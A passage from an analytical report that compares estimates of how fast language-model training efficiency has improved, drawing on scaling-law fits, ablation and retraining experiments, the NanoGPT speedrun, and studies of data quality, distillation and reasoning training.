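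Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. To express the newer model's better MMLU score as compute, it used the trend in scores among GPT models without reasoning training to estimate roughly how much larger a GPT-3-style run would have had to be to match it. The result is a gain of 2× to 5× a year, or about 30× to 3,000× over the five years. Uncertainty about the effect of extra compute on performance explains both the width of this range and the spread between the LLaMA families.

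Another long comparison starts from GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in early 2019 for about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay sceptical of claims of rapid efficiency growth, reports that Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, 600× less after seven years. The essay attributes about 6× of this to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100×, or 1.9× a year. Perhaps another 2.5×, which is a guess, came from running the hardware more efficiently, which saves money but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations. If that is right, training compute fell about 40×, or 1.7× a year. A model as small as GPT-2 may also gain less from modern methods than a large one would.

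### An estimate from time horizons

The time horizon offers a measure of capability in hours of human work instead of benchmark points. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that the horizon is a power of effective compute:

ln(Y) = constant + γ·(ln(A) + ln(C))

Y is the horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency multiplier, written g elsewhere in this report. The growth rate of A is the growth rate of Y, divided by γ, minus the growth rate of C.

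The estimate of γ from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is about 0.454, so tenfold more compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 3.3× a year. Raising 3.3 to the power 1/0.454 gives effective compute growth of about 14× a year. The published estimate for software is 3.5× a year (95% interval 2× to 37×), which leaves about 4× for raw compute.

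The estimate of γ rests on only two model families, Qwen and Llama, and their horizons are approximate. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than is usual for this metric. They also saw signs that the benefit of compute levels off in the largest models. If γ were 0.35 at the frontier, the same calculation would give software progress of nearly 8× a year.

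### Allowing for differences between developers

Whitfill's objection to the perplexity fit was that developers with better methods may also use more or less compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, partly addressed this by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(y/(1 − y)) for a score of y, from training compute, release period and developer.

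A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last period matched those from the first with 7.5× less compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the efficiency that all developers shared grew about 3.5× a year. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gain was 11×, or about 4.4× a year.

The results confirm that the assumption of equal methods is wrong. DeepSeek's estimated efficiency was 2.3× that of small developers, and Microsoft's was about 61×. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41× as efficient as one at the 10th. A single efficiency level per developer cannot capture that variation, so some bias may remain if a developer's largest models tend to use its best or worst methods.

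A second study from 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found less change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted this boundary to open models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The boundary barely moved on four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, but it kept rising on mathematics.

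This does not rule out software progress of several times a year. Most of the periods in the test were only three months long, and even 10× a year is only 1.8× in three months. Mertens and colleagues estimated the gain for models in general, whereas Zhang and colleagues tracked the best. If ordinary models were adopting methods that the best ones already used, the average could improve while the boundary did not move. Progress may also have been faster in mathematics, where post-training makes a large difference, than on tests of knowledge.

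### Catching up with a capability and extending the frontier

Scher presents his rates as measures of catching up and does not claim they apply to the most capable models. A developer trying to match last year's best model knows that the target is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on a stronger model's answers. A developer trying to exceed every existing model has no stronger model to learn from. Progress in catching up determines how soon many others can afford a given capability, while progress beyond existing models affects how fast the best models improve.

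Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the compute needed to reach that score fell 50× among major developers and about 8,000× when smaller developers are included. That averages roughly 6× and 60× a year, compared with 3.5× a year for shared efficiency. The 8,000× figure compares extremes, and one unusual model could skew it as much as it could skew Scher's lines.

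They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which is probably too high as a guide to recent progress. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000× between them, whereas a trend of 5× a year would give less than 20× between the two releases. Part of the discrepancy arises because Llama 2 70B was far from the largest model of its day. GPT-4 was already available, but they did not use it as the starting point.

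The 6× a year from frontier models in the Rosetta Stone data is therefore more relevant to forecasts of effective compute than Scher's 16× or 60×. Even that figure depends on the assumption that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the Rosetta Stone paper did not have enough data to test.

### The estimates together

The table gives the main estimates of software progress. Where a study reported only a total gain, the yearly rate is a conversion.

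| Source | Method | Period | Yearly rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with time terms, perplexity | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index, with k from LLaMA families | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index, with k from all models | 2023–2025 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
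| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index, regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Least compute in a capability band | 2023–2025 | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across bands |
| Scher | Least compute above a threshold | 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2× to 30,000× across thresholds |
| Scher | Overall judgement on catching up | Recent years and the next | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
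| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer effects, MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | 3.5× | None given for the yearly rate |
| Epoch AI | gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3 | 2020–2025 | 2× to 5× | None given |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | nanochat against GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 1.7× to 1.9× | None given |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, all training | Recent years | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

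Ho's best guess, from February 2026, is based on judgement, not a formula. It covers post-training as well as pre-training, which is one reason to go above the 3× of his 2024 paper. He calls the evidence shoddy and says the number might change from one day to the next. Compounded over three years, his interval runs from a total gain of 8× to one of 125,000×. Epoch AI's list of its own work, *AI software progress*, has entries up to September 2026 but no later estimate of the yearly rate.

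Most of the central values lie between 3× and 20× a year, but they are not independent. The Rosetta Stone paper, Scher, and Whitfill and colleagues all used Epoch AI's compute estimates, so an error in those estimates would affect all three. The rates above 10× come mostly from methods that follow whichever model used the least compute, or that cannot easily separate the effect of compute from that of date. The evidence best fits a rate of roughly 3× to 10× a year at the frontier, though faster rates are quite plausible for catching up.

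### The gap in compute data

Newer models should help to narrow the range, but companies have not published the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI can still score these models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped its index in September 2026 with 166. Without the compute figures, however, Epoch cannot separate the contributions of compute and software to the rise in scores. If effective compute grows 26× a year, for example, raw compute growth of 3× would leave almost 9× for software, and growth of 8× would leave only about 3×.

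The available compute figures mostly cover pre-training. Scher believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute of nearly all the models he used, with Grok 4 an exception. The omission matters more as developers use more compute for reasoning training. If post-training doubled a model's total compute and the figures covered only pre-training, the calculation would wrongly show a twofold gain in efficiency.

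## Experiments that retrain models with and without each innovation

Researchers can also measure efficiency gains without relying on AI companies' compute figures. They train one model with an innovation and another without it, count the operations each needs to reach the same performance, and divide one count by the other. Whitfill's objection does not apply here, because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets. The main drawback is cost, which usually limits academic groups to very small models. The most detailed study of this kind suggests that the most important innovations save a much larger share of compute in large models than in small ones.

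### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that pre-training became 22,000× more efficient by 2023. They began with ablation experiments, which replace one part of a modern model with its older equivalent.

The experiments covered parts such as Adam, an optimizer that sets the step size separately for each parameter, and the layers that normalize the numbers passing through the network. They also covered a newer way of encoding token order and a newer schedule for lowering the learning rate. None gave a compute-equivalent gain of 4× or more. Adam and placing the normalization layers earlier each gave about 2×, and most of the others gave less than 1.5×.

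The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separately measured gains suggests that a modern transformer should be 21.7× as efficient as the type of network it replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9×. For example, two changes that both make training more stable might each help on their own, but together help little more than either one alone. Multiplying published gains is therefore likely to overestimate the total.

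For innovations they could not test, Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network on each token; 3× for better data; and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9× from the innovations they did test gives a total of about 76×. That is 1.5× a year over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, and the total is about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

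Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) also found small gains in small models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained nanoGPT, an open-source GPT-style model, at two sizes. The innovations they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The innovations they expected to need a lot of compute made the small models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

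### From the LSTM to the transformer

Before the transformer, many of the best language models were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer can access every earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at eight widths. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. For each kind they fitted a scaling law with a loss floor of 1.9:

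L = 1.9 + K·C^(−κ)

The exponent κ was about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the LSTM's loss at C equal to the transformer's loss at C/f(C) gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ constant × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. The advantage was already growing within the range of the experiments. An earlier version of the paper reports it as 6.3× at a loss of 5.3 and 26× at the lower loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach.

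The other changes had little effect on the slope of the scaling line. The team built a "retro" transformer that reversed four improvements made since 2017, and its line ran almost parallel to the modern transformer's. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer, also shifted the line without changing its slope much. These innovations are scale-invariant, which means they save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, unlike the transformer, whose savings are scale-dependent.

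Some evidence from larger models supports this. Sanderson and colleagues used translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. In English-to-German translation, a basic transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP outperformed a group of older models trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23 times as much. In English-to-French translation, a larger transformer did about as well as a group of older models trained with 52 times as much compute. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20× to 50×, well above the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured at around 10¹⁵ FLOP. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since translation is a different task and the older models were not LSTMs.

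### Correcting the balance of parameters and data

The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and co-workers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4× larger and the data set only 1.9× larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2× each. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Later studies traced the earlier team's error to its small models, its omission of some parameters from the count, and its use of a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

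Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the error instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's fitted formula for the loss is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following Kaplan would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. Its loss would be about 0.53 above the floor, according to the formula. The best split of that compute is closer to 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A developer who splits compute optimally needs only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same loss as the Kaplan model, a gain of 3.7×.

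At other scales, the same calculation gives quite different answers:

| Training compute | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |

The two rules nearly agree in the range Kaplan studied but diverge beyond it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests this may be why the mistake lasted two years. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

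### Rebuilding the total for 2023

To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They took this figure from the trend among notable models, and the largest runs of that year used far more. The total has three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The switch from the LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule contributes 352×, and the later switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling contributes 3.7×. The scale-invariant innovations together contribute 2.6×, most of it from mixture-of-experts designs. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. That total, 3,400× over eleven years, is about 2.1× a year.

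The first version of the paper gave 725× for the first factor and 6,930× for the total. Gundlach and colleagues presented the work at ICML in 2026, and the abstract on the conference website still gives the higher total. Small changes in the fitted exponents can cause a difference this large. Over the range from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP, lowering the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.061 would double the transformer's estimated advantage.

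The 3,400× leaves out improvements in data and tokenizers. Including them at the small-scale values of 3× and 1.6× would bring the total to about 16,000×. The closeness of this total to Ho and colleagues' 22,000× is only weak confirmation, because the 22,000× is an extrapolation with a very wide interval. Byrnes notes that a complete account should also include some changes the experiments did not cover, such as methods for handling longer texts. If the listed innovations already explain nearly all of the gain, some of the estimates are probably too high.

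### How a few discoveries can produce steady growth

When an innovation's benefit depends on scale, the rate of progress depends on the method used as the reference. Suppose a developer adopts a modern mixture-of-experts transformer and keeps the design fixed, but increases training compute 4.2× a year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Compared with a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, efficiency stays at 2×, so progress is 0% a year.

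The apparent growth follows from the power law. If f(C) = k·C^x and compute grows as C₀·4.2^t, then

f(t) = k·C₀^x·(4.2^x)^t

The gain is multiplied by 4.2^x every year, so it grows exponentially even without new discoveries. With the rounded exponents from the LSTM experiments, x is 0.28 and the gain grows about 50% a year, somewhat less than the paper's 63%. If compute had grown only 2× a year, the same discovery would have looked like progress of about 20% a year. If compute had stayed constant, the gain would not have grown.

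The ablations suggest that large discoveries are rare and that small improvements fill the years between them, so progress seems to come in steps. But measured efficiency can still grow exponentially when developers use a discovery whose benefit grows with scale in ever larger training runs. That growth would slow if compute grew more slowly, even if researchers stayed just as productive.

It is less clear how much of Ho and colleagues' estimate arose this way. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that their data include models with similar compute from different years, so the fit should show no progress if the later models were no better. But the commenter acknowledged that compute and date are hard to separate in those data. Ho and colleagues' equation also uses the same scaling exponents for every year, so the time terms could include part of the benefit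 of a steeper scaling law. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho has some quibbles with the paper by Gundlach and colleagues but mostly endorses it, including its point about scale dependence.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the usual approximation, and the LSTMs were smaller. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the fitted lines by almost five orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP to check the estimate, and doing so would be impractical because an LSTM has to process tokens in order and cannot use thousands of chips in parallel as effectively as a transformer can.

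The LSTM's scaling line is less certain than the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both, and their transformer exponent is close to the exponent from an earlier study that used the same tokenizer. However, they found very little research on LSTM scaling to compare with. They took most of the other settings from a 2017 study of an LSTM with 10 million parameters and used a single layer at every size. Settings can matter a great deal. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings helped large LSTMs more than small ones, the transformer's advantage would grow more slowly with scale.

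This worry has a precedent. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, but a later study found only a very small gap with the right settings. Some errors could instead understate an innovation's benefit. For example, every training sequence was only 128 tokens long, which may hide part of the transformer's advantage on longer texts.

The list of innovations is also incomplete. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay named more than a dozen methods that the experiments did not test, all from recent models by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. One is the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2×. A coauthor replied that these methods came after the period the paper covers, which ends in the first half of 2023.

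The experiments also measure efficiency by loss on one fixed collection of web text, so they provide little evidence about training data and none about post-training.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the model's small sub-networks, called "experts", and the rest stay inactive. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, so N in the formula C ≈ 6ND counts only those.

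Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts design as a constant gain of 2×, but other studies suggest that the gain is larger and depends on scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models with equivalent dense ones, using over 300 trained models with up to 28 billion parameters. The advantage followed power laws in total compute and in the share of experts active for each token. In a test, a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the saving in training compute is roughly the ratio of their active parameters, or 7.2×.

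Sanderson and colleagues also use the training speed of Google's Switch Transformer to estimate a gain of about 7×, and class the design as one that needs large amounts of compute to improve efficiency. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek-V3 took one-eleventh as many chip-hours to train, but it differs from Llama in many other ways, including the type of chip. In another comparison, the gain was only 2.5×, as a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters matched the dense LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the compute.

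Both kinds of gain are possible in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly shifts the scaling line without changing its slope. But the direct measurements in *Towards Greater Leverage* are stronger evidence here, because the team systematically varied compute and design.

If the gain at 10²² FLOP is 7× rather than 2×, the total in the calculation above rises from 3,400× to about 12,000×, and almost all of it depends on scale. That figure is probably too high for 2023 because developers adopted the most efficient versions of the design later. If the gain grows with compute, the developer in the example who never updates a design would also progress by more than 0% a year relative to dense transformers, though still without any new discovery.

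### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a detailed record of progress at a small scale. Since May 2024, contestants have tried to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In the main track, the model can use about 124 million parameters on each token, and everyone uses the same web text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants started from a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a model released in 2019.

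By 2026, contestants had cut the training compute by a factor of roughly 30. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, this is about 1.6× a year. Using seven years makes sense if contestants mostly applied methods researchers had developed since 2019. But some of the improvements were new, and over the competition's roughly two years the same gain is more than 5× a year. The competition is therefore more reliable evidence of the total gain at this scale than of how fast researchers discover improvements.

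A rate of 1.6× a year matches the long-run figure from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' work. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they found a total gain of 155×, which is also about 1.6× a year if it covers 2012 to 2023. The agreement is weaker between 2019 and 2023, when the transformer was already in use. Their results imply a gain of only 2.9× over that period, whereas 1.6× a year would give 6.8×. The ablations may have missed useful innovations, or the contestants may have found tricks that work only for this task. The gains were slightly larger for smaller models, and the founder of the competition has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger sizes.

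Changes to the network's architecture contributed the most, ahead of the optimizer and low-level systems work. This breakdown is approximate because many records combined several changes, and an AI model assigned each record to a single category. None of the changes clearly showed the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, although a competition with a fixed model size is poorly suited to detecting it.

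The records also help show whether counting operations misses important savings, such as those from keeping chips busier or using less precise arithmetic. During the competition, such changes sped up training by only about 1.1×, and nearly all the rest of the reduction in training time came from doing fewer operations. The competition's starting code was already well optimized, so earlier savings of this kind may have been larger. Comparing GPT-2's original cost with that of a 2024 reproduction suggests they were a little over 2×.

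Large training runs show a similar pattern. According to figures collected by a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers achieved 30% of their chips' theoretical maximum speed with Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% with Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 40% with Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers have worked hard to raise this share, but much of their effort went into preventing losses as developers connected more chips.

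The speedrun also leaves out gains from better data, because its data stay fixed. Allowing roughly 10× for data and how it is used would raise the total gain since 2019 to about 300×, or 2.2× a year.

### Progress without more compute

Byrnes concludes that the core learning algorithm has improved much less than is usually estimated. Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he puts the gain since 2018 at less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2× for changes they did not study. He has never trained a language model and describes his conclusions as tentative. His allowance for mixture-of-experts is below the 7× reported in some of the studies above.

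He does not claim that AI models have improved this slowly overall. He puts better data, longer context windows and reasoning training into separate categories and thinks they matter a great deal. In his tentative breakdown of the savings between GPT-2 and nanochat, the learning algorithm contributes 5× and better data 8×.

Byrnes is also sceptical of an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that software progress was about 4× a year in 2025. Byrnes suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of chip capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore the share to 60%, they might record a 1.5× improvement in efficiency. But someone who has already counted all the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by multiplying by 1.5. Some of Byrnes's readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may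 be much faster than the average since 2018. Amodei also has access to unpublished results that outsiders cannot check.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast efficiency would improve if compute stopped growing. It uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results and spreads the gains over 2017 to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every seven months with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the fixed-compute gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so progress since then would be much slower still. Spreading the same gain over 2012 to 2023 gives a doubling time of 18 months.

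Even if efficiency gains depend on scale, future progress at constant compute need not be slow. Forethought points out that some useful innovations that did not work at earlier scales may work in today's large training runs. Researchers could keep finding and applying them for some time after compute stopped growing. Larger runs may also make good ideas easier to notice. At a scale where a well-made transformer is 1,000× as efficient as an LSTM, even a badly made one might be 100× as efficient, so researchers would easily notice the difference. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the gain is less than 10×, poor settings could hide it completely.

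Forethought thinks that the gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, an important part of post-training, probably depends on scale too. This training rewards correct answers, and small models may produce too few of them to learn much. But no published experiment measures the compute-equivalent gain from this kind of training over a wide range of model sizes, as the LSTM experiments do for the transformer.

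## Studies of training data, distillation and reasoning training

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out a puzzle in his own best guess of 10× a year. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both models are transformers. DeepSeek-V3 adds a mixture-of-experts design and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but retraining experiments have found far smaller gains from such changes. Better data and post-training are the obvious candidates to explain the rest. Researchers mostly measure their effects with benchmarks instead of loss.

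### Gains from better training data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, tried to separate the contributions of data and training recipes by combining old and new versions of each. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of text and one published recipe, which covers architecture, optimizer and settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from much larger web crawls. Patel and Han trained models on these combinations with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

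At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12× and the newest recipe a gain of 3.7×. Averaged over six years, these gains are 1.51× and 1.24× a year. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as the recipe.

Changing the recipe and the data together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44×. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But that analysis used a smaller compute budget and only one training run per combination. The 15× is the safer figure for the total because Patel and Han measured it directly.

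The 1.57× a year from these runs is about half the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. One likely reason is that the runs were so small. Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of them. Some changes to the training recipe mainly keep training stable in bigger models, a benefit that small runs can't measure. The gain from better data, however, could shrink with scale, because large models have more capacity to spare for poor text. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large run has to repeat it many times.

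*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from larger runs. It kept the recipe fixed and varied only the data in 416 experiments, using up to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Data selection methods that did well in small runs also tended to do well at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. Better data therefore seems to keep its advantage at that scale, although a stable ranking does not show whether it grows or shrinks.

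Li and colleagues compared four older web collections. Models trained on them scored between 34.2 and 36.9 on an average of 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect score. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets in the study were within 3× of one another in compute efficiency. A model trained with the same compute on Li and colleagues' new collection, DCLM-Baseline, scored 44.1, and Gundlach and colleagues put the collection's claimed efficiency gain at 10×. The key step in building it was a simple classifier that kept the top 10% of documents. In a longer run, a model trained on this collection plus code and mathematics scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6× more compute.

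The two studies agree fairly well that public data improved about tenfold, and the second suggests that much of the gain came in a jump when filtering improved. Filtering alone can't keep producing such gains indefinitely. Most of Patel and Han's collections were selected from the same web crawl, which they call a finite stock. They did not test synthetic text or text written by paid experts.

### Data chosen for the tests

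In the same experiments, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older and much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han think much of the Pile's variety did not help because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English. A coding test might have reversed the order. One reader objected that they should have compared perplexity instead, but perplexity on any chosen text favours models whose training data resembles that text.

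In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) makes a broader argument about the match between training data and tests. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2 and writes that their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 was also trained on more data in total, which takes more compute for a model of the same size, so only part of the improvement is an efficiency gain.

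Millidge likens the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over successive generations. A child who has practised for an exam since birth will outscore an equally able child who has never seen one. He guesses that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Few users want that skill, so they still benefit from the change. But an efficiency gain measured on mathematics questions may not apply to tasks that developers did not prepare for.

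The improvement does not depend on models having seen the test questions. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU from their data, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. However, they trained their filter to favour documents that resembled instructions with answers, or popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. When they used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the average score in that comparison fell from 41.0 to 35.7. The best filter may work partly because it selects text similar in form to the tests.

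Millidge also cites AI companies' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he can tell. Developers also pay for copies of websites and other simulated settings in which models practise tasks. This spending shows that companies value such data, but not how much compute the data saves. Millidge says his case is "theoretically just vibes", and adds that changes to algorithms have begun to matter more since 2024. To settle the question, he proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han did this on a small scale about a year later, and their results support him on the direction of the effect, at least for filtered web text.

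### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation and synthetic data can save much more compute than filtering. The essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. DistilBERT's training was therefore about 33× as efficient as BERT's by the usual count, which leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

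A larger hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher with 100 billion parameters. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP at about two operations per parameter for each token. The company uses another 6 × 10²² FLOP to train a student with 10 billion parameters on that text. The older method, which uses no teacher, would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the student's score.

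| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²² | 50× |
| Also writing the text | 2.6 × 10²³ | 12× |
| Also 1% of training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²³ | 8× |
| Also all of training the teacher | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 0.3× |

The third row would apply if the company used the same teacher for a hundred students of this kind. All four answers are correct, but a company that already has access to a strong model cares mainly about the first two rows. The last row gives the computation it took to reach this capability for the first time. Estimates that mix first-row figures with figures for models that had no teacher overstate progress in training methods.

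The puzzle about GPT-2 involves one such case. Ho and Berg note in *Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. So some of DeepSeek-V3's apparent efficiency came from compute spent on another model.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders because the student learns from answers that the teacher can already give. Leaders can still benefit by letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best answers and training it to produce similar answers more quickly. Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its leading reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. But he is not convinced that distillation explains the estimates of fast progress, since some of the studies that produced them tried to exclude distilled models.

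### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models are a clearer example of a change that improved the frontier itself. Ho and Berg estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

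Estimates of the gain from reasoning training range from roughly 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×, across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Ho and Berg think reasoning training probably added less than 20% to total training compute, so almost all of the gain counts as greater training efficiency.

The result may be too low because later GPT models also had better training methods, which makes extra compute look more effective than it was. The choice of model pairs could also make the result too high or too low. For instance, Ho and Berg had to assume that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training.

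Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which allows a rough division of the gain between training and longer thinking. About half of the gain remained without extended thinking on a logarithmic scale, so if the total is 10×, training and longer thinking contributed about 3× each. Longer answers may account for some of the training half, because even without extended thinking the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking raised the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20 times.

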